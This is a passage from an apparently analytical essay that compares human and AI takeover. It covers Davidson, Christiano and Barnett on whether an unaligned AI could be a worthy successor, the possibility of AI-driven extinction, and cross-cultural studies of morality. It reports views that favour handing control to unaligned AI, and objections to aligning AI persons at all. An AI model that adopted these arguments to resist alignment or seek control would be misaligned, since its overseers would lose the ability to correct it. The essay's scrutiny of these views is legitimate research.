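The bell curve is also misleading about the worst outcomes. Because it gives AI scores a wider spread, it puts far more AIs than humans at the very lowest scores. Davidson believes these scores would be more common among humans, since people sometimes do evil out of sadism or revenge and an AI with alien values would have no such motive. Developers will also try not to reward sadism or vengefulness. A reader who agreed with him listed reasons people hurt each other, including envy, religious dogma, tradition and the idea that suffering gives life meaning. Causing pain seldom helps achieve other goals, so the reader thought an AI would rarely adopt it unless a human had given it that aim.

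A small change to the first version of the example accounts for this. Suppose an AI's future can be no worse than an empty universe, which scores −1.5. The AIs with values below −1 then average −1.42 instead of −2.16, slightly better than the human average of −1.53. The order reverses again, this time without a separate trait for respect for limits.

But we can't assume a firm limit on how bad an unaligned AI's values could be. The critic who expects an AI's goals to be more or less random thinks that goals exactly opposed to ours are about as likely as aligned ones. On that view both are rare, but an AI with opposed goals could be as bad as the worst sadist. An indifferent AI might also create minds that suffer, because they were useful to it. If Davidson is right, deliberate cruelty is less likely under an AI, but his argument doesn't rule out these other ways of causing suffering.

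Like Herd, he expects security and abundance to remove some of a human ruler's reasons for cruelty. Another reader thought even a terrible dictator would mostly harm those near him, since few people have strong preferences about other galaxies. The reply was that most people have views about how others ought to live, some of them ugly. A ruler with such views could want to control distant colonies he had never seen.

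### Costly mistakes

Davidson calls the difference in competence between an AI and a human ruler "a very big deal". A ruler of the whole reachable universe would face problems no politician has faced. He might meet rivals who threaten to do something terrible unless he gives in, and might make a public commitment that leaves neither side able to back down. He might allow research into an invention that can destroy any civilisation that makes it; the vulnerable world hypothesis is that such inventions exist. Davidson also lists the possibility that the ruler lives in a simulation, and acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely intelligent, so Davidson expects it to avoid large and obvious errors.

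The writers who most fear AI would agree about its ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explaining the danger in *The Problem*, expects smarter-than-human AI to drastically outperform people in speed and working memory, and notes that evolution didn't optimise our brains for science. But Davidson concedes that a human who followed an AI's advice could handle these problems equally well. A human who has taken over the world with a superintelligence already has the best adviser available, so the AI's advantage is only as large as the ruler's tendency to ignore advice, which many rulers have had.

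Competence is also good only when it serves a good goal. In the first version of his note, Davidson remarked that a political leader's competence often matters more than good values. This is most true when leaders all want roughly the same things, such as peace and a growing economy, and differ in how well they achieve them. If an AI's goal is to fill space with something worthless, its competence will make the waste more complete. A foolish tyrant may lose power by making a mistake.

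One reader thought humans were less dangerous than a superintelligence because a human can never be as powerful and needs the cooperation of many other people, but that a human with the same amount of power would probably be scarier. An obedient superintelligence would remove most of the difference in power.

### Extinction and the overall comparison

The critic who raised misgeneralised goals also thought an AI takeover was more likely than a human one to end in extinction, whether or not the AI's goals were alien. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives one reason. Humans who built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. To prevent this while leaving people alive, the AI would have to watch everyone constantly, which sounds much harder than taking them apart for their materials.

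A human ruler would also worry about rivals, but he could forbid the research without removing his own species. Davidson notes that some people may not care about human extinction as such. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "successionism" for views that could lead someone to accept extinction. A successionist with a superintelligence might hand the world to machines on purpose, which would remove much of the advantage the critic sees in human rule.

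Davidson's selection argument is about how well the winners would use the resources of reachable space. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could accept the argument and still prefer a human ruler, who is more likely to let them live.

One reader of Davidson's note thought its arguments supported the opposite conclusion, that human takeover would probably be better, though with significant uncertainty. Much of the note supports this reading. Davidson says that conditioning on takeover should make us more worried about AI, and he expects future training to include proportionally less kindness than today's. His main remaining reasons to prefer the AI are that the humans who seize power may be exceptionally bad, and that humans are more likely to be cruel on purpose.

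Another reader expected AI and human takeovers to have similar ranges of outcomes, because alien values would often lead to extinction but quite a few people's values might lead to something worse.

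## The case that an unaligned AI's future could be valuable in itself

Davidson's defence of AI rule depends on machines having absorbed some human decency, but another defence doesn't. An AI that shares none of our morals might still fill space with minds that enjoy their lives. Those lives could be valuable even if no human would choose to live them, so a universe without people could still have value.

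Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up this idea in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He thought the question was badly neglected but still strongly preferred aligned AI. Barnett goes further in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He doubts that alignment clearly improves the future if the future is judged by its total happiness.

### What makes a good successor

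Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has a value of 0 and an aligned AI has a value of 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be at least nine-tenths as valuable as an aligned AI.

His guess for unaligned AI in general is much lower. He thought that AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover about 25% of the value people lose by failing at alignment, and that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. An average of 25% could mean that every unaligned AI would recover a quarter of that value, or that one in four would recover nearly all of it and the rest none. In the second case, it matters a great deal which kind people build.

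The value of extinction may not be 0 either. One reader of the essay pointed out that if humanity died out in a nuclear war, aliens might later settle the same region of space. An expansionist AI with no moral worth would take that space from them, so it would be much worse than the war.

### Children and corporations

Many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AI to children, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton does. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Sutton asking whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. Christiano finds it just as realistic to compare AI to a corporation, though he doesn't put much trust in either comparison. People create companies too, but few would be glad to see an automated PepsiCo spread across the galaxies,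 doing some machine version of maximising profit.

Christiano also warns against confusing an AI whose welfare matters with an AI whose goals are good. A toddler's welfare matters enormously, but nobody would let toddlers govern. Companies may soon be able to build AI that is very good at winning sympathy, so a machine with PepsiCo's goals might seem more human than people do, and anyone who doubted it would seem monstrous. He admits that too little sympathy is also a danger, since people can be terrible to creatures that deserve better.

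Barnett is more comfortable with the comparison to children. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would give unaligned AIs legal rights and some control of the future, just as he would for human children who don't share his exact values. This proposal is more modest than accepting a takeover, which would give an unaligned superintelligence sole control rather than the small share a grown child has as one voter among millions.

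### Civilisations that trade places

Christiano's own reason for accepting some unaligned AIs starts from the golden rule. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth ruin the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons he would hesitate to let one country ruin another. Because humanity came first, it has all the power over any AI it might create. If using that power to keep unaligned AI out means a serious risk of extinction, people who follow the golden rule might prefer to hand over control.

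Christiano illustrates this with an example he calls "completely insane". Suppose people simulate an Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. They then show its inhabitants the real world and give them control of it. The simulated people would think much faster than we do, and an ecological disaster couldn't kill them, so he expects their risk of extinction to be lower than ours. If every civilisation in the universe did the same, each would give up its home and receive another from somebody else. He thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

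But some civilisations would accept such a gift and never make one. Suppose there are 100 civilisations, of which 50 are willing to hand over control and 50 are not. If all of them gamble on alignment, 45 of each kind survive. If the willing ones instead hand over to civilisations picked at random, half of their 50 homes go to unwilling ones. The unwilling then have 70 homes, because they receive 25 and keep 45 of their own. The willing have 25, just over half of the 45 they would have had if they had gambled too.

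Christiano's solution is to test first whether the simulated civilisation would hand over control in the same position. If willing civilisations give their homes only to each other, they end up with all 50, and unwilling ones end up with 45. He adds that we may be in a simulation ourselves, run by somebody to see whether we are kind, in which case being kind would get us out.

Readers thought the test would be harder than it sounds. Whether the simulated people hand over control depends on what they expect of the people they simulate, whose decision depends on a third civilisation, and so on. A perfect simulation also takes at least as much computing power as the civilisation inside it uses, so the simulators would have to predict the decision from partial evidence. One reader suspected this could be about as difficult as alignment. The reply was that anyone able to rerun evolution could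 put individuals and groups through the decision many times and study what they do.

Nobody is likely to build an AI this way, and Christiano calls the method hideously intractable. He uses it to show that at least one kind of unaligned AI would be a good successor. The argument assumes that simulated people's lives matter, and it depends on those people being a lot like us. Christiano doubts that moral worth would change if the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones. An AI that a company trains to write software differs from us by much more than that, so the argument offers little reassurance about the machines people are building.

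### Alignment by another route

Several readers thought that any good successor would in effect be an aligned AI. One argued that if you would trust a simulated civilisation with the universe, you must expect it to be more or less friendly, whether or not anyone designed it to be. Another said that a good successor could come only from a process that roughly copies human values, such as a rerun of evolution or an attempt at alignment that almost worked.

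Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is therefore aligned. A simulated civilisation, however kind, is unaligned because it is not trying to do what we want. The first reader accepted that this cleared up the apparent confusion.

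The rest of the objection is about how much a good successor's values must overlap with ours. People can judge a successor only by their own values, so it has to share something with them. But approving of a life takes much less overlap than wanting to live it. The same reader noted that we can value someone's pleasure in things we wouldn't enjoy. We would not approve of a mind whose goal was to suffer as much as possible, and the reader thought very few people would want a boring civilisation either.

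People might build a good successor without solving alignment if a wide range of minds unlike ours would pass this looser test. If only minds very close to ours would pass, Christiano's case becomes much like Davidson's, and the AI would still have to acquire human values.

### Whether machines would feel anything

Barnett's case relies much more on consciousness. He starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whether people or machines have it. On this view, alignment would improve the future only if aligned AIs were more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious or to create conscious beings, and Barnett finds only weak reasons to believe either.

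He thinks consciousness arises fairly easily in complex minds. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, although the last ancestor they share with us was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. Evolution may therefore have produced consciousness at least twice, in very different brains. Most theories of consciousness also describe it as a way of processing information, which a machine could do.

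Soares, by contrast, expects very few randomly produced superintelligences to be conscious. One of Barnett's commenters traced this kind of disagreement to the view that intelligence is a search for ways to reach a goal. On that view, joy and curiosity are among the things people search for, and the search could run without them. The octopus is then weak evidence that AIs would be conscious, because it shows that evolution often produces consciousness, and a machine built purely for search might never need it. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* similarly notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

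If machines are conscious, an AI pursuing a pointless goal might still have a worthwhile life. Barnett imagines a civilisation of paperclip makers who take satisfaction in every new paperclip. He compares them to someone who wants a luxury watch. The owner's pleasure in the watch may matter a lot, even though the watch itself matters very little. In the discussion of his own essay, Christiano thought that an AI's preferences were far more important than its experiences. He argued that a mind that isn't trying to create good lives is unlikely to create many by accident.

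Consciousness can also make a future worse, since an indifferent AI might find it easier to direct workers that feel pain. One commenter doubted that clever minds would need anything as crude as pain, but thought that fear and stress could be useful to them. So Barnett's argument works only if the machines' lives are good on balance, and their being conscious doesn't guarantee that.

Other moral theories put less weight on experience. If satisfying preferences is what counts, an unconscious AI that gets what it wants might also add value. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen asks whether a being can matter morally even if its life can't go better or worse for it, since some of our duties to people are based on respect rather than welfare. An AI with no welfare might then have a claim not to be destroyed. But that claim would add nothing to total wellbeing, so billions of such machines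 would not make a good future by Barnett's standard. Introducing a 2025 interview with Mogensen, Qureshi and Wiblin warn that people could be badly mistaken about what makes an AI matter, and that this could be among the largest moral errors in history.

Happiness may not be enough to make an AI a worthy successor either. An Astral Codex Ten essay treats machines as more acceptable heirs if they are clearly distinct individuals, and leaves open whether many copies of one model would be more like a nation or a hive mind. It also gives weight to art, philosophy and curiosity. A paperclip maximiser would study physics to make better paperclip machines, but it might have no use for music.

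### What owners would do with obedient AI

Barnett's comparison also depends on how well people would use an AI that obeyed them, and he expects them to use it mostly to get richer. People spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. He cites American figures for 2019 in which gifts and charity made up only 3.1% of household spending. People today are far richer than their ancestors, but he doesn't think it's obvious that they give away a larger share of their income. Companies could in theory sell an AI that worked for the good of every sentient being, but most buyers would want one that worked for them.

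The owners' consumption could also cause suffering. Most people eat meat, although many admit they dislike what it does to animals. If AIs that could suffer turned out to be more productive, owners would have to choose between their own interests and the AIs' welfare. Barnett expects that people would usually choose selfishly in such conflicts, so he thinks an aligned AI could even make the future worse.

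People also have principles that conflict with maximising happiness. Many would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy machines, and no government forces people to have children to create more happy lives. Barnett concludes that human control would not mean control by utilitarians. He argues that an AI trained on human writing would probably share many of our moral concepts and might be more utilitarian than we are, but he accepts that an AI can learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences.

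Making an AI obey could itself be wrong if the AI is a person. Bradley and Saad (2025) warn in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that aligning AI systems could involve mistreating those that merit moral consideration. In *Against Safety and Alignment*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects to making AI persons safe and aligned because he thinks we have a duty to give any persons we create adequate self-respect. If they are right, a controller who was kind to every human might still be wronging the superintelligence that served him. This is an argument against owning such a machine, but it doesn't show that a free one would create a better universe.

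### The altruistic minority

A commenter on Barnett's analysis replied that he was looking for value in the wrong place. The commenter expected some people to spend a long time reflecting on their values, with advice from much more intelligent minds, and some of those people to devote their resources to creating good lives. Value that someone creates on purpose could be far denser than value that arises as a side effect of economic activity, so this minority might produce most of the good in the universe. (Whether reflection would lead different people to similar conclusions is a separate question.)

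The size of this effect depends on how much more value computing power produces when it is used to create good lives than when it is used for ordinary consumption. Suppose a civilisation uses 95% of its computing power for consumption, and altruists use the other 5% to create good lives. If each 1% yields 1 unit of value when used for consumption and 100 when used to create good lives, the total is 595, of which the altruists contribute 500. If their share falls to 1%, the total drops to 199. But if creating good lives is only twice as productive as consumption, the same fall in their share reduces the total only from 105 to 101.

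The commenter also thought that altruists might end up with more than their share of the computing power. If 90% of people mostly compete for status, they may spend their money on land on Earth or the most impressive stars. The other 10% could then buy vast amounts of computing power cheaply.

Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much when people create it for themselves. He added that a small population of very rich humans might produce less wellbeing than a much larger population of AIs, each consuming less. The commenter thought both amounts were negligible compared with the value people could create on purpose, and guessed that current training methods would give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world but no desire for pleasant experiences of their own.

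Another commenter used a simple model to explain why human control should look better to someone with particular values. In the model, a million possible sets of values fit humanity's moral concepts. Humans hold 1,000 of them, including that person's, and give each equal weight, so that person's values get a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the same million, so that person's values get an expected weight of 1 in a million. The same reasoning applies to utilitarianism, since some people already support it.

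Barnett replied that future generations of humans will also have different values from ours, and that people don't usually consider this a catastrophe. The commenter expected future humans to stay closer to us than an AI would, because they will share much more of our background, including pleasure, pain and empathy. The model makes the gap look enormous because it assigns no worth to any values except your own. If quite different values would still lead to happy lives, the gap is much smaller.

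In a separate discussion, one participant roughly estimated how much value the future would keep if someone or something else controlled it instead of the participant. Human control would keep about two thirds of the value and a misaligned AI about a ninth, making human control about six times as good. These estimates exclude acausal trade, which the participant thought might provide half of the misaligned AI's total value. The participant was "incredibly unconfident" in the numbers, and another person guessed that a misaligned AI's future would be worse than nothing.

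These replies assume that many people share control, so some of them will reflect and some of those will be altruists. If one ruler owns everything, there may be no altruistic minority to buy the spare computing power. The outcome then depends on whether that ruler reflects and cares about strangers, and the sixfold advantage might disappear.

Christiano would still choose an aligned AI over an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because the aligned AI leaves people free to think longer before making permanent decisions. Barnett answers that this freedom is valuable only if people would use it well. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) suggests handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. But the AIs would first have to be aligned, coherent and well-tested, so the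 proposal doesn't support letting an unaligned AI take over.

### The people already here

A future could be good by Christiano's or Barnett's standard even if everyone now alive died at its start. Christiano mostly sets aside what would happen to people on Earth and asks how a successor would use the other stars and galaxies.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* considers a different moral view, on which improving the lives of those who exist now or will exist soon matters most. Barnett finds this view compelling too, and says that alignment is clearly valuable under it because almost everyone wants to live. Alignment is also clearly valuable to someone who cares most about the survival of the human species, a concern Barnett doesn't share. In a later essay, *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he calls that concern a probable bias in favour of human beings and admits that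 his position is unpopular.

He thinks human extinction would be terrible, but not far worse than what will happen anyway, since billions of people will die of old age over the coming decades. This comparison leaves out the years that children and young adults would lose, and the fact that nobody would have agreed to the loss.

He also cites the economist Chad Jones, who modelled how much extinction risk people might accept in return for the wealth AI could bring. If each doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth accepting. If the benefits of extra wealth shrink faster than that, people should accept much less risk, unless AI also lets them live much longer. But people in this model accept the risk in the hope that AI will make them richer and healthier, which is no reason to welcome an AI that replaces them.

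AIs could have nearly all of space without anyone dying. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a compromise in which AIs with a huge capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. In the Milky Way alone, the human share would be at least 10 million stars.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) finds this alarming, because nobody controls the development of AI precisely enough to guarantee the human share. It argues that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and the AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. It cites Andrew Critch's estimates that about 10% of people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect machines to be morally better than us, and about 5% because they expect machines to be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's guesses, and accepting extinction in theory is very different from trying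 to cause it. But the worry about guarantees is reasonable, because humans would keep their 0.01% only as long as the AIs with the other 99.99% respected the agreement, and nobody could make an unaligned superintelligence do that.

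## How much of human values is shared

The case for trusting almost any human with a superintelligence depends on people wanting broadly the same things. People probably have the same mental equipment because they share an evolved design, but that doesn't settle how far they agree about right and wrong. Oliver Scott Curry, an Oxford researcher who helped carry out two large studies of the question, wrote in a 2019 World Economic Forum article that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." His evidence is good, but much of that code concerns how people treat their own group.

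### Seven norms in sixty societies

Donald Brown's list of human universals, which Yudkowsky cites, includes moral ideas such as reciprocity, generosity, empathy, hospitality and respect for property. But in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse point out that Brown gave no data for these claims, and they treat his list as hypotheses.

Curry and his co-authors theorise that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. People gain by working together, but they can also cheat each other or fight over what they produce. The researchers use game theory to identify seven kinds of behaviour that help solve these problems: supporting your family, supporting your group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They predict that every society will consider all seven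 morally good.

To test this, they used an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed accounts by people who have lived in a society and studied it. They chose 60 societies from six regions. For each, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and a trained ethnographer had stayed for more than a year and learned the language. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and noted whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the prediction, checked the paragraphs the first two had marked as relevant.

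"Is It Good to Cooperate?", a 2019 study of ethnographic records from 60 societies, found 962 moral judgements of cooperative behaviour, and 961 were positive. The exception was among the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. But seven other paragraphs in the records describe the Chuuk as valuing respect for property.

This is strong evidence against the view that morality varies without limit. It is weaker evidence that all seven norms are universal, because many ethnographies don't mention all of them. The researchers found fairness in only nine societies. Their strict rule for counting it excluded general praise for sharing, and at first the third reader's judgements about fairness agreed poorly with theirs. Nine societies are also too few to rule out exceptions. If 28% of all societies rejected fairness, a random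 sample of nine would miss every one of them about one time in twenty. Respect for property appeared in 54 societies, and a random sample of that size would miss every exception equally often if about 5% of all societies rejected it.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words and phrases linked to each norm in 9,653 paragraphs, such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness. The table compares the two studies' results, though the later study's figures for bravery also include generosity.

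| Norm | Share of 60 societies, read by people | Share of 256 societies, read by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | 78% |
| Helping family | 78% | 80% |
| Helping the group | 73% | 90% |
| Returning favours | 72% | 74% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 84% |
| Bravery | 53% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 47% |

The machine's figures are too high. Among paragraphs that people had already read, it flagged 579 as approving of family duty. The human readers had found only 138, 110 of which the machine also flagged. Alfano and colleagues think it overcounts by about the same amount everywhere, so they infer that the norms are roughly as common in the other 196 societies as in the first 60. That inference is reasonable, but the second study isn't an independent check because it uses the same archive and theory as the first.

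### The same values in a different order

Two societies can share all seven norms and still disagree about what to do when the norms conflict. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how strongly people held each norm, but they had the impression that some societies put family above the group and others did the opposite. In some, the duty to take revenge was overwhelming, while in others people gave up revenge to keep the group together.

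In a comment published with their paper, the philosopher David Wong gives an example of disagreement within Confucianism. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Wong doubts that such conflicts always have a single correct resolution.

Surveys also find that people share values but rank them differently. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten values he considers universal, which cultures prioritise differently. Curry and his co-authors use Schwartz's surveys of students in 20 countries as evidence that people widely approve of group loyalty and respect for authority.

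*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate it was to do 15 things, such as kissing, arguing or eating, in ten settings, such as a funeral or a party. They also answered nine questions that set one moral concern against another, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies that gave more weight to care and liberty than to loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, but stricter about behaviour that had bad effects on others in a particular setting. In the 26 societies with comparable data from twenty years earlier, norms had generally become more permissive.

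More than half of the participants were students and their average age was 27, so the survey may miss some of the disagreement between generations. Rules about kissing on a bus are also weak evidence of how someone would run the world. The question about pain and loyalty is more relevant, because someone who controlled a superintelligence could settle that conflict for everyone at once. If he put loyalty first, he could be very harsh with people he considered disloyal, even though all his subjects would recognise his values.

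### Praise and practice

The studies of ethnographies record what societies call good. An approving mention of "family loyalty" counted whether or not people were loyal to their families. One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* observed that people "talk a nicer game than they act", and another reader accepted this despite disagreeing with much of his argument.

Some societies openly expect people to put their own interests ahead of fairness. In one Greek village in the archive, people assumed that nobody, not even a brother, could be impartial when his own interests were involved, so they drew lots. They clearly valued fairness, but didn't trust anyone to act fairly unless forced to.

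People also tend to favour whichever version of a norm benefits them. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, in another comment on Curry and colleagues, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other and then divided the earnings. The player who worked more thought it fairer to take three times as much, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. A ruler could believe in fairness, as both players did, and still always conclude that it required what he already wanted.

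Experimental games give more direct evidence about behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Many people offer half. Curry and his co-authors cite games run by Joseph Henrich's team as evidence that people in many cultures spontaneously choose equal shares. However, a reader of Davidson's note thought even splits probably reflect the culture of rich countries and are less universal than they seem.

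Even if everyone offered half, the game would not show what an unchecked person would do, because the other player can punish a low offer. Nobody could punish a ruler with an obedient superintelligence. The theory behind the seven norms suggests this difference would matter a lot. Curry and his co-authors say that one way to settle a dispute is to divide the goods in proportion to each side's bargaining power, which produces equal shares when the sides are equally strong. The same rule would give everything to a side that had all the power.

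A ruler's moral feelings might persist after he stopped needing other people, because a feeling can outlast the conditions that produced it, as Soares believes human kindness did. But the theory explains why people who depend on one another develop morality, so it gives us little reason to expect much morality from a person who depends on nobody.

### Insiders and outsiders

Several of the seven norms protect only some people, so someone could follow them and still treat outsiders appallingly. Curry and colleagues counted approval of favouring your own group, taking its side in disputes and going to war to defend it as group loyalty. They counted revenge as a form of reciprocity, and included a rule against stealing "from your group at least" under property.

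Earlier surveys of the anthropological record suggest that norms of group loyalty and revenge are common. Loyalty to the local community was moderate to especially high in 77 of 83 societies. Revenge was a duty in 48 of 80, and 90 of 168 considered it legitimate for one family group to take vengeance on another.

The examples in Alfano and colleagues show that an act can be a crime against a neighbour but an achievement against an enemy. The Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. On the island of Wogeo, people thought it a good joke when their boys stole vegetables from another village. Among the Pashtun, an unavenged murder dishonoured the victim's family. The researchers' list of words for disloyalty to a group includes "apostasy" and "heretical", so a fanatic who persecutes unbelievers may be taking a very common norm of group loyalty to an extreme.

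Respect for property can also coexist with slavery. Curry and his colleagues note that societies differed considerably in who could own what, and in whether people could own other people.

The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises Curry and his co-authors' theory of morality as cooperation for neglecting disgust and the moral ideal of purity. Replying to a similar criticism, they say disgust becomes a moral matter when it helps solve a problem of cooperation. Their examples include avoiding cheats, but also expelling heretics and keeping away from "unclean" castes. So even if they can explain purity as cooperation, it is cooperation among some people at the expense of others.

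Distance also weakens moral concern. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read short stories to 237 adults in places as different as California, a Ukrainian village and Tsimane' communities in the Amazon. In the stories, a man did something seriously wrong, such as beating his wife, raping a stranger or bribing a witness so that an innocent person was punished. People rated how bad the act was, then rated it again supposing that a respected local authority had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

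In all seven places, people judged the acts less harshly if they were distant in time or space. An authority's approval had the same effect in four places, and the results in the other three leaned the same way but weren't statistically significant. The effect of distance is worrying if one person rules a civilisation that covers many star systems, since almost everyone he could hurt would be far away. He would also be the authority, so his approval would make other people less likely to object.

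But Fessler and colleagues found only that distance made the acts seem less bad, not that it made them acceptable. On average, about 95% of people rated each act as bad or extremely bad when they first heard the story. An older study of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which Curry and colleagues list in a supplement to their paper, found general agreement on how serious various offences were and how severely to punish them. The psychologist Paul Bloom suspects that someone who walked up to another person and punched them in the face would have a lot to answer for anywhere in the world.

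Curry and his co-authors disagree with Bloom about whether the shared moral code contains a general rule against hurting people. They don't think harm is wrong in itself by universal standards. In their view, people condemn it when it damages cooperation, approve of it as punishment or self-defence, and may regard it as neutral in a conflict between groups. If Bloom is right, there is a general rule, but every society has found plenty of exceptions to it.

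### The person who would rule

These studies describe societies or average opinions, whereas a superintelligence might answer to one person. Bloom mentions friends who think family ties have no special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and his co-authors reply that such people are outliers. That is a good answer to whether a norm is widespread, but the person who seizes absolute power could be an outlier.

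Small samples can easily miss rare types of people. Suppose one person in a hundred feels no concern for strangers. A random group of 32 adults, the size of the Californian sample in the study of distant wrongs, would include no such person about 72% of the time. If it did include one, the group's average would hardly change. A society can sincerely praise generosity while a few of its members feel none. An ethnographer would record the praise, and probably the gossip about those few, but the table would show only that the society values generosity.

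The evidence is most useful for predicting what large numbers of people would choose together, and much less useful for predicting the choices of someone who gained power because he differed from most people.

### What people would want after reflection

A defender of human control could answer that today's disagreements don't matter much in the long run, because people with enough time and knowledge might come to want nearly the same things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, calls this convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

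Carlsmith asks why Yudkowsky's argument about AI shouldn't also apply to the values of two humans. Two sets of values might agree in every familiar case, but a superintelligence can search through vastly more possibilities than anyone has ever considered, and the best of these by one set of values may be worthless by the other. Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument to explain why a slightly misaligned AI would be a disaster.

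Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then go to different towns. Nearly all the theories agree that you should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But a utilitarian who took his theory to its limit might fill the universe with drugged rats, while a religious believer might want everyone to sing hymns forever. Carlsmith adds that classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill space with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

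Even people with the same moral theory might come to disagree about what is valuable. Two classical utilitarians could settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might consider the other's universe a waste. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with futures of endless repetition or pleasant illusions, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy almost all value.

People's values are also partly about themselves. If Bob wants the best for Bob and Sally wants the best for Sally, reflection may clarify what each of them wants without bringing their values closer together. And if there are no moral facts to discover, people can't correct their values the way they correct a false belief about the weather. Each person's conclusions may depend on the values they started with and the order in which they considered the arguments.

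How much these differences would matter depends on what kind they are. Suppose Anna and Ben both value happiness and discovery, but Anna weights happiness at 60% and discovery at 40%, and Ben does the reverse. If the value of a future is the weighted sum of the two, Anna would spend every resource on happiness and Ben would spend every resource on discovery. Their universes would have nothing in common, but Ben's would still be worth two-thirds as much to Anna as her own.

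If the two values are multiplied instead, with the weights as exponents, Anna and Ben would each want a mixture. Anna would spend 60% of resources on happiness and Ben 40%, and his universe would be worth 92% as much to her as her own. But a universe created by a ruler who cared nothing for discovery would be worth nothing to her.

The cross-cultural evidence mostly shows people ranking the same values differently, as Anna and Ben do. This suggests that an ordinary person's ideal future would keep much of what others care about. But the evidence can't rule out the deeper differences Carlsmith has in mind, because anthropologists haven't studied what people would want if they could rearrange a galaxy.

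Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, both in leaving others alive and in making the future a pleasant place to live. He doesn't believe that all humans are as bad as paperclip maximisers by one another's values. He points out that someone who followed the argument for that claim all the way would trust only himself as he is at this moment, since even reading a book might change his values slightly.

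One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that population growth also adds people whose values differ from ours, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. That is true, but those people share power with us. Carlsmith notes that because of checks and balances, we never have to find out what our neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators.

### People who would resist reflection

Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that malevolence and fanaticism could survive even if humanity spent a very long time thinking about its values. Fanatical ideologies typically forbid criticism and treat doubters as evil, so a believer may refuse to start reflecting. Some malevolent people dislike their cruel urges and would get rid of them if they could. Others approve of these urges and consider empathy a weakness, so reflection might only make them crueller. Althaus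 doesn't know how many people belong to each group, and no survey has settled the question.

He also quotes Christian theologians who thought carefully about morality and still expected the saved to enjoy the punishment of the damned. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed would rejoice in it, and Jonathan Edwards wrote that the sight of hell would increase their happiness forever. These examples show that years of serious thought needn't make someone more merciful, though they don't prove that either man's views would have survived the far greater reflection a superintelligence could offer.

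In a podcast interview that Althaus quotes, Holden Karnofsky sees no reason to assume that a head of state with terrible values would become nice once he was rich, powerful or uploaded to a computer. He expects some people to build an AI to promote their religion rather than to help them question it. He adds that some people intend to do nasty things and would still want to do them if they knew more.

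Althaus's claim is strongest for people who would never choose to reflect. Reflection might lead them to decent values, but an obedient superintelligence would act on the values they have now.

### Disagreement about facts

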